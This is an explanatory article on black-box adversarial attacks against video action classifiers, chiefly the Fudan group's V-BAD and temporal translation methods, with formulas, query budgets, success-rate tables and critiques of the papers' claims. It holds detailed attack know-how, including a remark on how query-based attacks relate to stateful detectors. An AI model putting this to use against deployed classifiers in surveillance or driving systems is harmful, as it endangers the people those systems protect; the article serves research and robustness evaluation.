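# Fudan Vision and Learning Lab's adversarial attacks on video recognition models

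## How a video classifier can be attacked without access to its parameters

A video classifier is a neural network that labels what happens in a short clip, such as archery or typing, and gives the label a probability. Such models are used in surveillance, in fall detection at homes for the elderly and in self-driving cars. Between 2019 and 2022, a group around Yu-Gang Jiang, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, published several ways to make these models mislabel a clip through changes meant to be too small for a viewer to notice. V-BAD, from 2019, finds the changes by sending the model many trial versions of the clip. Temporal translation, from 2021, uses a different video model to create the altered clip and sends the target model only the finished version.

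### The attacker's problem

A classifier $f$ takes a clip $x$ as a block of numbers, with one brightness value for each colour of each pixel in each frame. Training sets the model's parameters, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make a loss $J(f(x), y)$ small. The loss measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the clip to make the loss large. An input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example.

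"Slightly" needs a definition, and both attacks use the same one. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the most by which any single pixel value may change. With $\delta$ for the whole block of changes, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, wrote the objective as

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

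where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single change in the block. The budget caps each value separately. It puts no limit on how many values change, so an attacker can use all of them.

The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $y^*$ in advance and minimizes $J(f(x+\delta), y^*)$. V-BAD covers both kinds, while temporal translation covers only the untargeted kind. For both kinds, the attack success rate is the share of attacked clips that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

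### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, parameters included, and can compute the adversarial gradient: the direction in input space along which the attacker's loss changes fastest. Call its components $g_i$, one per pixel value. For small changes the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the best choice is to add $\epsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and subtract $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014:

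$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big).$$

The attack needs only the signs of the gradient. The predicted gain is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, with one term for every pixel value in the clip, so changes too small to notice individually can together change the label.

The approximation holds only close to the original clip, and one full step of size $\epsilon$ may overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips every value back to within $\epsilon$ of where it started. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the more general form. After each step of size $\alpha$ it applies a projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which returns the clip to the nearest permitted point:

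$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

Under a per-pixel budget, PGD's projection is the same as BIM's clipping, so the two methods are nearly identical, except that PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. The iterated version of temporal translation takes ten BIM steps. V-BAD takes PGD steps using an estimated gradient instead of the true one.

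### Two substitutes for the missing gradient

With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the target model returns. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which introduced V-BAD, assumes that the attacker sees the top label and its probability and can send at most 300,000 queries per clip. The attacker cannot compute the gradient, but there are two ways to replace it.

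A query-based attack estimates the gradient by changing the clip slightly and measuring how the target model's output probability changes. Finite differences do this along one chosen direction at a time, in the simplest case a single pixel value. Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead add random noise to the whole clip over many trials, then average the noise patterns, weighting each by the loss it produced.

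In a transfer-based attack, the attacker uses the gradient of a surrogate model to which they have full access (the Fudan papers call it the white-box model). They run FGSM or BIM on the surrogate, then submit the finished clip to the target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, even one with a different architecture. The attack doesn't leave thousands of near-identical clips in the operator's logs, but it needs a surrogate suited to the task, and the attacker gets no feedback from the target while building the clip. Optimizing the clip further on the surrogate can also make it less effective against the target. BIM is more effective than FGSM on the surrogate, but its examples can fit that model so closely that they transfer less well.

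Estimating gradients from queries looks especially hard for video because a clip has so many dimensions. One colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, while a clip of 32 such frames, the input size in the temporal translation experiments, holds 4,816,896. Pixel-by-pixel finite differences would need at least one query per number to estimate a single gradient of the clip, about sixteen times V-BAD's entire query allowance. Sampling random noise needs fewer queries, but it also becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. The cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically around one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 1/390 for the image and 1/2,200 for the clip. An attacker therefore needs about 32 times as many samples for the clip as for the image to get an equally accurate estimate.

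Jiang and colleagues wrote that videos often have about 100 times as many dimensions as images, and inferred that black-box attacks on video would generally need about 100 times as many queries. The first figure is high for their own clips, which had 32 or 64 frames and therefore 32 or 64 times as many dimensions as an image of the same resolution. The second does not fit their results. Their baseline, adapted from an image attack, used NES to estimate the gradient for every pixel value. Its successful targeted attacks took between about 63,000 and 160,000 queries on average, close to the roughly 100,000 they cite for images from ImageNet, the standard large image collection. The baseline failed on up to 40% of clips, so the extra dimensions do make video harder to attack, but an attack can evidently succeed with a very rough estimate of the gradient.

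### Target models, datasets and budgets

The V-BAD experiments attacked two video classifiers. The CNN+LSTM model uses a convolutional neural network (CNN) to extract features from each sampled frame and a recurrent network (LSTM) to combine them over time. I3D, the "inflated" 3D network, extends an image network's two-dimensional filters into the time dimension, so that each filter covers several frames at once.

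The temporal translation experiments used three newer designs:

- The Non-local network inserts five blocks into I3D that compute the response at each position from all positions in the clip.
- SlowFast has a slow pathway for spatial content and a fast one for motion.
- The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) merges features from several depths of the network to handle actions performed at different speeds.

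Wei and colleagues tested each design with two image networks as its backbone, ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-101, which made six models. They used the three ResNet-101 models as surrogates.

The test clips came from three public collections of human action videos. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes, HMDB-51 has 6,849 clips in 51 classes, and Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 clips in 400 classes. V-BAD was tested on all three, and temporal translation on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. Both evaluations used one clip per class, chosen at random from those the models already labelled correctly, so that existing errors would not count as successful attacks. The samples are therefore small, and on HMDB-51 a single clip changes the success rate by about two percentage points.

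The selection also excludes many clips. Before any attack, V-BAD's CNN+LSTM model correctly labelled only 44% of HMDB-51 test clips, and I3D reached 65% accuracy on Kinetics-400. The temporal translation study used only clips that all six models classified correctly, which probably favours clear-cut cases and, if anything, makes the attack harder.

The two papers state their budgets on different scales. V-BAD's was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary 8-bit video. The temporal translation paper gives 16 without naming a scale, but a budget of 16 with a step size of 1.6 makes sense only on the 0 to 255 scale. Its attacker could therefore change each pixel value by about a quarter more than V-BAD's could. Both teams describe changes of this size as imperceptible, and neither reports a test with viewers.

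### The researchers

Linxi Jiang, Shaoxiang Chen and Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan's School of Computer Science developed V-BAD with Xingjun Ma and James Bailey of the University of Melbourne. Linxi Jiang and Ma shared first authorship. Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen, Zuxuan Wu and Yu-Gang Jiang wrote the temporal translation paper, and all four gave Fudan addresses. Wei had come from Jilin University, his affiliation on an earlier paper with the group.

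Neither paper lists the Fudan Vision and Learning Lab as an affiliation. The link comes from the lab's own website, which lists V-BAD under ACM Multimedia 2019 and temporal translation under AAAI 2022. The site gives the lab's full name as the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory and identifies Yu-Gang Jiang as its founder. It has no member roster, but Wu describes himself as a member on his home page. Ma co-wrote many of the lab's later papers.

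### Who was first

The claims that V-BAD and temporal translation were firsts are both inaccurate as worded. Jiang and colleagues described V-BAD as, to the best of their knowledge, the first black-box attack framework for videos. Two years later, Wei and colleagues described temporal translation as the first work on transfer-based black-box attacks for video recognition models, also to the best of their knowledge.

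By March 2017, outsiders had fooled a video model through its public interface. *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (2017) describes inserting a photograph, such as one of a car or a plate of food, into a video at regular, widely spaced intervals. A follow-up that August, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017), presents the method as a targeted attack. When the image was in the first frame of every second, all the labels that Google's service returned for the video's shots related to the image. These were black-box attacks on video, but they replaced whole frames, whereas V-BAD addressed the problem of making small pixel changes.

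Attacks that make only small changes to a video appeared in 2018, at first with white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. In March, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) of Tsinghua University attacked CNN+LSTM-style models in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. Altering one frame out of 40 fooled the model on 59.7% of videos. (Xingxing Wei, who later wrote a paper with the Fudan group, is a different person from Zhipeng Wei.) In July, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) attacked C3D, an earlier 3D network, in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. They trained a generator to produce a single perturbation that works on unseen clips, which suits live streams because the upcoming frames are unknown. The model misclassified over 80% of the clips showing the chosen activity and still labelled most others correctly.

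Wei, Zhu and Su had also tested whether perturbations built on one of four models transferred to the other three, with success rates from 66.7% to 97.1%. They did not present the test as a black-box attack, and by their description the four models were closely related, differing only in the part that combines the frames.

The clearest precedent is *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, November 2018), a Duke University study of classifiers that take optical flow as input. Optical flow is the estimated movement of each point between one frame and the next. Traditional flow algorithms are hard to differentiate, so no usable gradient passes back through them to the pixels. The Duke team put FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow, in front of the classifier to obtain a gradient for the video frames. They applied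 the one-step sign formula to all 11 frames of a stack, then gave the altered frames to two classifiers that they treated as black boxes, built on the traditional flow algorithms TV-L1 and Farnebäck.

At the largest perturbation budget, 0.035 (about 9 of 255, if the scale runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely from the figures), accuracy fell from 69.6% to 29.8% on the TV-L1 classifier and from 68.9% to 28.0% on the Farnebäck one. At the smallest budget, accuracy barely changed. The one-step version of the attack used no queries. A second version combined transfer with a few queries, altering frames one by one until the black-box model misclassified the video.

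The conditions were favorable for transfer because all three classifiers used the same network design and training videos, and the team had tuned FlowNet2 to imitate TV-L1. It was still a transfer-based attack on a video classifier, three years before temporal translation. It also counts as black-box under the V-BAD paper's definition, which includes transfer from a surrogate.

The Fudan group knew of the Duke team's black-box attack, which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2020) described in *Heuristic Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* as using the transferability of adversarial examples. Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen and Yu-Gang Jiang co-wrote that paper and, a year later, the one on temporal translation, which does not cite the Duke work. V-BAD does not cite it either, but that omission is easier to excuse because V-BAD and the Duke paper appeared within a year of each other.

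V-BAD was still the first of these attacks to estimate a video model's gradient from its outputs, and it did so with few queries in both untargeted and targeted attacks. The Duke and Tsinghua teams tested transfer only as a side experiment, while Wei and colleagues made it their main question. They measured transfer between models that process time in different ways, proposed a reason why it is weak between them, and built a method to strengthen it.

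## V-BAD and the attacks that query the target model

Without access to the target model's gradient, V-BAD uses image models to make a rough guess at how each pixel value should change, then queries the target model to correct the guess region by region. Jiang and colleagues use only the top label and its probability from each query, and they limit the attack to 300,000 queries. US patent 10,783,401 covers the method.

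### One step of the attack

V-BAD alters the clip in many small steps. Each step begins with a tentative perturbation, a rough guess at the adversarial gradient that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value. The guess comes from three public networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169. The attacker has full access to these networks, so they can compute which pixel changes would move a network's internal features for a frame towards a chosen set of features. These are the features of the corresponding frame in a clip of the target class for a targeted attack, or of random noise for an untargeted one. At each step, a random mask leaves out some of the features so that the same bad guess does not keep recurring.

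The attack then divides every frame into an 8 by 8 grid, which gives 2,048 patches for a clip of 32 frames. V-BAD keeps the pattern of pluses and minuses inside each patch fixed and searches for a single weight for the whole patch. The direction of patch $m$, written $u^{(m)}$, is an array the size of the clip that equals the guess inside the patch and zero elsewhere, scaled to length 1. For frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker now estimates how the loss responds to 2,048 weights instead of about 4.8 million pixel values.

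NES makes this estimate from $\lambda = 48$ queries. Each query uses a random set of weights $\delta_k$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a small step size $\sigma$:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{\lambda\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}\delta_k\;\ell\Big(x+\sigma\sum_m \delta_{k,m}\,u^{(m)}\Big).$$

$\ell$ is the attacker's loss, which V-BAD minimizes. If a larger weight on some patch tends to raise the loss, the high-loss samples will mostly have positive entries for that patch, so the patch's average is positive. The samples come in 24 opposite pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$. V-BAD replaces the raw losses with values based on their ranking.

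Finally, the attack multiplies each patch direction by its estimated weight, adds the results to get $\hat g = \sum_m \hat v_m u^{(m)}$, and makes one PGD update against the sign of $\hat g$. Since the update uses only signs, all those queries settle one yes-or-no matter per patch: whether to apply the guess as it stands or reversed. (The pseudocode for the targeted attack leaves out the sign function, although the main formula has it.)

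The step size $\sigma$ is 0.001 for untargeted attacks and 0.000001 for targeted ones, on a scale where one brightness level of 8-bit video is about 0.004. The trial clips therefore differ by far less than one level. A service that accepts only ordinary video files would round away nearly all of these differences, so the attack as published needs a target model that accepts unrounded pixel values.

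### Why the result is a projection

Suppose NES worked perfectly. The weight for patch $m$ would then be the slope of the loss along $u^{(m)}$, which is the inner product of $u^{(m)}$ with the true gradient $g$, and the combined estimate would be

$$\hat g=\sum_m \big(u^{(m)}\cdot g\big)\,u^{(m)}.$$

Each term is the projection of $g$ onto one patch direction. The patches do not overlap, so their directions are perpendicular, and each has unit length. The sum is therefore the projection of $g$ onto the space that the patch directions span. No other combination of these patches comes closer to the true gradient.

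Suppose a "clip" of four numbers has gradient $(3, 1, -2, 0)$ and the guess is $(1, 1, -1, 1)$, with both split into two patches of two entries. The first patch direction is $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$. Its inner product with the gradient is $4/\sqrt2$, so the patch contributes $(2,2,0,0)$. The second direction, $(0,0,-1,1)/\sqrt2$, has inner product $2/\sqrt2$ and contributes $(0,0,-1,1)$. The sum is $(2,2,-1,1)$, whose cosine with the gradient is $10/\sqrt{140}$, or about 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the guess alone.

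Reversing the guess makes its cosine −0.80. Every $u^{(m)}$ changes sign, but so does its inner product with $g$, so the result is still $(2,2,-1,1)$. This helps explain why V-BAD did better on UCF-101 clips with the image models' guesses than without them, even though those guesses had an average cosine of −0.00027 with the true gradient. A guess can point the wrong way in every patch and still be useful, provided that the pattern within each patch resembles the gradient's pattern or its negative.

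### Targeted attacks start from another clip

An attacker who sees only the top label's probability cannot measure progress towards any other label. This is not a problem in an untargeted attack, because the true label stays on top until the attack succeeds. In this case, V-BAD starts from the original clip and keeps the perturbation budget at 0.05 throughout.

For a targeted attack, V-BAD starts from a different clip that the model already assigns to the target class. The budget, which is the most any pixel value may differ from the original clip, starts at 1, the full range of pixel values, so any clip is allowed. V-BAD then shrinks the budget towards 0.05 and moves the altered clip closer to the original, accepting a step only if the model still ranks the target label first. If more than half of the trial clips lose the target label, it halves the PGD step size. After 100 failed attempts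 to reduce the budget, it halves the size of the reduction it attempts. At the end, every pixel value is within 0.05 of its value in the original clip, and the model still outputs the target label.

### Results on the models of 2019

Jiang and colleagues compared V-BAD with two attacks adapted from work on images. P-BAD is the pixel-by-pixel NES baseline and uses 96 queries per estimate. SR-BAD starts from a guess of +1 everywhere and groups the pixel values at random. Neither attack uses image models. Each table cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

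| Target model and dataset | V-BAD, targeted | SR-BAD, targeted | P-BAD, targeted | V-BAD, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 98.0%, 60,687 | 96.0%, 67,909 | 96.0%, 104,986 | 100%, 3,642 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 96.8%, 34,260 | 96.1%, 40,824 | 96.8%, 62,744 | 100%, 1,152 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 100%, 54,528 | 98.0%, 63,761 | 97.0%, 84,380 | 100%, 1,012 |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF-101 | 93.1%, 84,294 | 45.5%, 147,322 | 60.4%, 159,723 | 100%, 784 |
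| CNN+LSTM, HMDB-51 | 98.0%, 44,944 | 82.4%, 67,037 | 90.2%, 72,697 | 100%, 197 |
| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 97.0%, 70,897 | 73.0%, 109,314 | 85.0%, 117,368 | 100%, 293 |

V-BAD's advantage depends heavily on the target model. In targeted attacks on I3D, it needed only 11 to 16% fewer queries than SR-BAD. On the CNN+LSTM model, it needed 33 to 43% fewer and succeeded far more often. That model reads each frame with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, which is closely related to the ResNet-50 behind V-BAD's guesses, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this similarity helped. The evidence that image models help against a video model that is not so similar is therefore much weaker, though the group later built a transfer-based attack that uses only image models.

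The team also tested V-BAD's parts separately on clips from 20 UCF-101 categories. All 20 attacks succeeded with guesses from the three image models, using 49,797 queries on average. Using a single image model raised the average to 57,361. Random guesses raised it to 107,499 and lowered the success rate to 95%. Dividing the clip into random groups of pixel values instead of square patches took 77,881 queries, presumably because it broke up local patterns in the guess. Replacing NES with finite differences lowered the success rate to 70%.

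These averages leave out failed attacks, which sometimes changes the conclusion. A guess of +1 everywhere averages 51,786 queries against 107,499 for a random guess, but it failed on 30% of clips. Counting each failure as 300,000 queries raises the averages to about 126,000 and 117,000, and the advantage disappears. In the main comparison, leaving out failures favors the baselines. For targeted attacks on the CNN+LSTM model with UCF-101, the same correction raises V-BAD's average to about 99,000 and SR-BAD's to about 231,000.

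V-BAD's final gradient estimate was still very rough. Its cosine with the true gradient averaged 0.0047, compared with 0.0035 for SR-BAD and 0.0030 for P-BAD. For a clip of 4.8 million numbers, theory predicts a cosine of about 0.0032 from P-BAD's 48 pairs of random probes, close to the measured value. For V-BAD's 24 pairs, it predicts 0.0022 if the signs within the patches are random. The number of patches does not change this prediction, because fewer weights are easier to estimate but capture proportionally less of the gradient. Using patches therefore does not improve the estimate by itself, but V-BAD reached about twice the predicted value, which suggests that the image models contributed useful patterns.

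The team rebuilt both baselines inside V-BAD instead of running the original image attacks. SR-BAD even uses NES where the attack it was modeled on used finite differences. Rebuilding the baselines isolates the effect of the guesses and patches, but the comparison cannot show whether V-BAD beats the best image attack of its time.

### Changing fewer frames, or adding comments

The group's next query-based attack, the heuristic attack that Wei and colleagues published in 2020, was designed to use fewer queries by leaving most of the clip unchanged. It adds two filters to Opt-attack, an image attack that searches for the direction in which the smallest change alters the model's label. The first filter measures how much each frame matters to the attack and excludes unimportant frames, as long as the average change stays below a bound. The second uses a standard saliency detector to confine the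 changes to the parts of a frame that stand out, such as a person in the foreground.

In untargeted attacks on C3D and a CNN+LSTM-type model, the filters reduced the median number of queries by 28 to 32% in three of four tests and by 26.8% in the fourth, C3D on HMDB-51. The paper's claim of more than 28% on both datasets is slightly too high. Most of the reduction came from restricting the attack to salient regions. Selecting key frames alone reduced queries by about 9% on C3D with UCF-101 and increased them on the other model. In targeted attacks, the full method reduced queries by 8 to 29%, but in one case the average change to the clip more than tripled.

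All attacks succeeded, partly because the method has no fixed perturbation budget. The paper does not compare the attack with V-BAD, although Linxi Jiang and Yu-Gang Jiang co-wrote both papers. Untargeted attacks took a median of 8,422 to 13,312 queries. These figures are much higher than V-BAD's but not directly comparable, because Opt-attack keeps searching for a smaller change after it has fooled the model, while V-BAD stops at the first success within its budget. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), a different group at Fudan, replaced the frame-selection rule with an agent that learned by trial and error which frames to choose.

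Jiang's group then stopped trying to make its perturbations invisible. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI 2022) camouflages the attack as bullet-screen comments, which are viewers' remarks that scroll across a playing video. An image-captioning model writes the text from the clip's first frame. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then chooses the position and transparency of four comments. Its reward rises as the true label's probability falls, and it is penalized when comments overlap.

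The attack fooled three models on 90.1 to 99.5% of clips, using 949 to 4,273 queries on average and comments that covered 4.8 to 7.5% of the picture. Random placement with the same number of tries fooled C3D on 68.8% of UCF-101 clips, compared with 90.1% for the trained agent. Random placement alone reached 98.0% against one of the other models on HMDB-51, but that model was easy to mislead because it correctly labelled only 34.9% of test clips before any attack. Chen and colleagues argue that viewers would not find the comments suspicious, but they tested this with a saliency map rather than with viewers.

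### What other teams measured

Outside tests confirm that V-BAD works, but it needed more queries than first reported. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Motion-Excited Sampler*, ran it on I3D and on TSN2D, which uses two-dimensional image filters. For untargeted attacks, they used a smaller perturbation budget of 0.03, allowed up to 60,000 queries and counted each failure as 60,000. V-BAD succeeded on 91.1 to 100% of clips and averaged 495 to 17,638 queries. On I3D with UCF-101, it averaged 8,819 queries, more than twice the original figure.

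The same experiments compared V-BAD with Bandits, a 2018 image attack that carries information over from one gradient estimate to the next, which Zhang and colleagues extended to video. The V-BAD paper had not included this comparison. Bandits needed fewer queries than V-BAD in four of eight untargeted tests, including three of the four on I3D, but V-BAD was clearly better on UCF-101 against both models. Bandits was already available when V-BAD appeared, so V-BAD's lead over image attacks was less general than the baselines in its paper implied.

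Zhang and colleagues' own attack rearranges random noise so that pixels moving the same way in the clip receive the same value, then estimates the gradient from that noise. The version based on motion vectors needed 23 to 92% fewer queries than V-BAD across the eight tests. In targeted attacks on TSN2D with HMDB-51, at the original budget of 0.05 but with a limit of 200,000 queries, V-BAD succeeded on 64.9% of clips and the motion-based attack on 92.2%.

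Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, introduced GEO-TRAP, which draws noise for a single frame and then shifts and rescales it for the others, using three numbers per frame. They did not rerun V-BAD, citing Zhang and colleagues' result. GEO-TRAP fooled SlowFast on 98.8% of UCF-101 clips with 1,547 queries on average, while the motion-based attack needed 4,673. They also tested the Fudan group's heuristic attack, which succeeded in only 70 to 87% of untargeted attacks on UCF-101, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack stopped making progress when its gradient estimate fell to zero, which happened often.

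*Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Xingxing Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) reports the least favorable results for V-BAD, after running its released code against four models. On UCF-101, V-BAD succeeded on 75 to 84% of clips in untargeted attacks and 47 to 63% in targeted ones. These attacks were limited to 15,000 and 30,000 queries respectively, a twentieth and a tenth of what V-BAD was designed for. Successful targeted attacks on UCF-101 had originally taken more than 60,000 queries on average, so a success rate of 47 to 63% within 30,000 does not indicate that the method fails. The paper's own attack, AstFocus, trains two agents to select frames and regions and estimates the gradient only there. Under the same limits, it succeeded on 90 to 99% of clips in untargeted attacks and 76 to 100% in targeted ones.

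Later work narrows the search further. Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025), in *TenAd*, restrict the changes to low-rank patterns. The simplest is a product of four lists of numbers, for width, height, colour and time, which together have just 483 entries for a clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to choose where to add noise, blur or dead pixels. On UCF-101 they report success rates of 81 to 96% with 306 to 3,243 queries. Their V-BAD figures for that dataset appear to be reprinted from the AstFocus paper, which gives identical ones. The comparison with V-BAD is also loose because their agents learn from the target model's outputs on a training set, while the reported query counts cover only the test clips, and because their distortions have no stated per-pixel budget.

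An operator who monitors queries may detect an attack that uses only a few hundred. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector for image classifiers that compares incoming queries with earlier ones. On ImageNet pictures, it identified attacks after 45 queries on average. V-BAD sends 48 near-identical clips to estimate a single gradient. Nobody has shown that the detector works as well on video, where harmless clips from a fixed camera can also look alike. In the image tests, overlapping backgrounds caused some false alarms.

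## Temporal translation and attacks that transfer between video models

Temporal translation builds the altered clip on a surrogate model, but a clip that fools one video model often fails to fool another. Wei and colleagues argue that this happens because models base their labels on different moments of a clip, so an attack fitted to the surrogate misses the moments that determine the target model's label.

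### Do video models rely on different frames?

To test the idea, the team used three measures of how much each frame mattered to a model. Zero-padding replaces one frame with zeros and records how much the loss rises. Mean-padding instead replaces the frame with the average of the frames before and after it. Grad-CAM, a standard method, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layers to map which parts of an input drive a label. The team averaged this map over each frame.

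They then ranked the frames by importance and compared the rankings of each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation. If a clip has $T$ frames and the ranks of frame $j$ in the two models differ by $d_j$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{T} d_j^2}{T(T^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The team averaged the results over 400 Kinetics-400 clips for its six models, two each of the Non-local, SlowFast and TPN designs.

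| Importance measure | Same design, different backbone | Different designs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-padding | 0.19 to 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Mean-padding | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 to 0.74 | −0.02 to 0.24 |

Models of different designs produce different rankings, but they may not rely on different moments. Neighboring frames of a clip are nearly the same, so replacing one with the average of its neighbors changes very little, and incidental differences can decide the ranking. Even two versions of the same design correlate at only about 0.2 on the padding measures. Wei and colleagues did not report how stable a single model's ranking is when the clip changes slightly, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

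Which designs are most alike also depends on the measure. Non-local and TPN are the most similar pair by Grad-CAM, at 0.21 to 0.24, but the least similar by zero-padding, at 0.06 to 0.07.

A low correlation does not establish the cause of poor transfer either. Models of different designs also differ in how they process shapes and textures, and any of these differences could stop an attack from transferring. The team did not report whether attacks transfer better on clips for which two models rank the frames similarly, which would be a more direct test.

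### From shifted images to shifted clips

The remedy comes from work on images. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed that image models defended against adversarial examples rely on different regions of a picture than ordinary models do. Their translation-invariant attack (TI) therefore optimizes one perturbation over many copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels. Their best attack fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average, without querying them.

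Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 225 copies. To avoid computing 225 gradients, Dong and colleagues assume that a small shift leaves the gradient almost unchanged. Averaging the shifted gradients then amounts to blurring a single gradient with a fixed kernel, so TI takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack.

Temporal translation shifts the clip in time instead, and it computes every gradient. With $f$ as the surrogate and $\delta$ as the perturbation so far, the combined gradient is

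$$g=\sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\,TR_{-i}\Big(\nabla_x J\big(f(TR_i(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big).$$

$TR_i$ moves every frame $i$ places later, and frames that pass the end wrap around to the start. The shift length $L$ is the largest number of frames the clip moves. $TR_{-i}$ moves the gradients back so each lines up with its original frame before the attack sums them with weights $w_i$.

For a four-frame clip A B C D with $L=1$, the surrogate receives three versions: D A B C, A B C D and B C D A. The first version produces four blocks of gradients in the order D, A, B, C, and shifting them back restores the order A, B, C, D. The third version's gradients are shifted in the opposite direction to restore the same order. Frame A now has three gradients, computed when it was second, first and last.

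Suppose that for one pixel value in frame A these gradients are −3, +2 and −2, and the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The weighted sum is −0.25, so temporal translation lowers the pixel value. An ordinary attack would raise it, because the gradient in the original clip is +2, but raising it helps the attack only when frame A comes first.

Wei and colleagues tried three sets of weights, each scaled to add up to 1:

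- Uniform weights give every version the same share, $1/(2L+1)$.
- Linear weights fall in a straight line as the shift grows.
- Gaussian weights are proportional to $e^{-i^2/2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma=L/3$.

The default is $L=7$ with Gaussian weights, which gives the unshifted clip a weight of about 0.171, each one-frame shift 0.156 and each seven-frame shift 0.002. The unshifted clip and shifts of up to three frames together account for 87% of the total weight. The models use every second frame of the video, so the largest shift covers 14 original frames, or about half a second.

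Each update takes 15 gradient computations, so a ten-step attack takes 150. These run on the attacker's own hardware, whereas V-BAD's targeted attacks needed tens of thousands of queries to the target model.

The algorithm printed in the paper adds $\alpha g$ to the clip at each step, apparently omitting by mistake the sign function that FGSM and BIM use. Raw gradients can be so small that such a step would barely change the clip. The code that Wei and colleagues released does take the sign of $g$, so the experiments probably did too. The code also uses different linear weights, $1-|i|/(L+1)$ before scaling instead of the printed $1-|i|/(2L+1)$. At $L=7$, a seven-frame shift counts for one eighth as much as the unshifted clip in the code, but for more than half as much by the printed formula.

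### When shifting changes nothing

Suppose that the surrogate's loss stays exactly the same whenever a clip moves round the loop, so that $J(f(TR_i(x)),y)=J(f(x),y)$ for every clip. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$TR_{-i}\Big(\nabla_x J\big(f(TR_i(x)),y\big)\Big)=\nabla_x J\big(f(x),y\big).$$

Every term in the sum is then the ordinary gradient. Since the weights add up to 1, $g$ is also the ordinary gradient, and temporal translation becomes plain FGSM or BIM. The method can help only if the surrogate responds to a frame's position in the clip, or to the cut that appears where the last frame meets the first.

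This fits poorly with the team's diagnosis. A surrogate might recognize archery from the frame in which the arrow leaves the bow, wherever that frame comes in the clip. Shifting the clip would not make the surrogate rely on any other frame, so the combined gradient would depend on that moment as much as before. Temporal translation reduces an attack's dependence on a frame's position, but the importance test compares models on the same unshifted clip and cannot separate position from content. The method may still work, but the test does not explain why it should.

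### Success rates

For each of the three surrogate models, the attack altered one clip per class, which came to 400 clips from Kinetics-400 and 101 from UCF-101. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, as confirmed in the code.

Wei and colleagues report average success rates of 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101, but do not say which variant of the attack produced them. The rates match none of the combined attacks they tested, and the plain ten-step attack did much worse, which leaves the plain one-step version.

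The averages also seem to leave out one of the five targets for each surrogate. Three surrogates with four targets each make 1,212 attacks on the UCF-101 clips, and 589 successes would give 48.60%. With five targets there would be 1,515 attacks, and no whole number of successes gives that percentage. The missing target is probably the ResNet-50 version of the surrogate's own design. If so, the averages measure transfer between different designs, which is harder than transfer within one design.

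The size of the improvement depended on the surrogate. With Non-local-101 as the surrogate and the two TPN models as the targets, one-step temporal translation beat the other transfer attacks by more than 30%, presumably in percentage points. The ten-step version beat BIM by a similar margin with Non-local-101 or SlowFast-101 as the surrogate.

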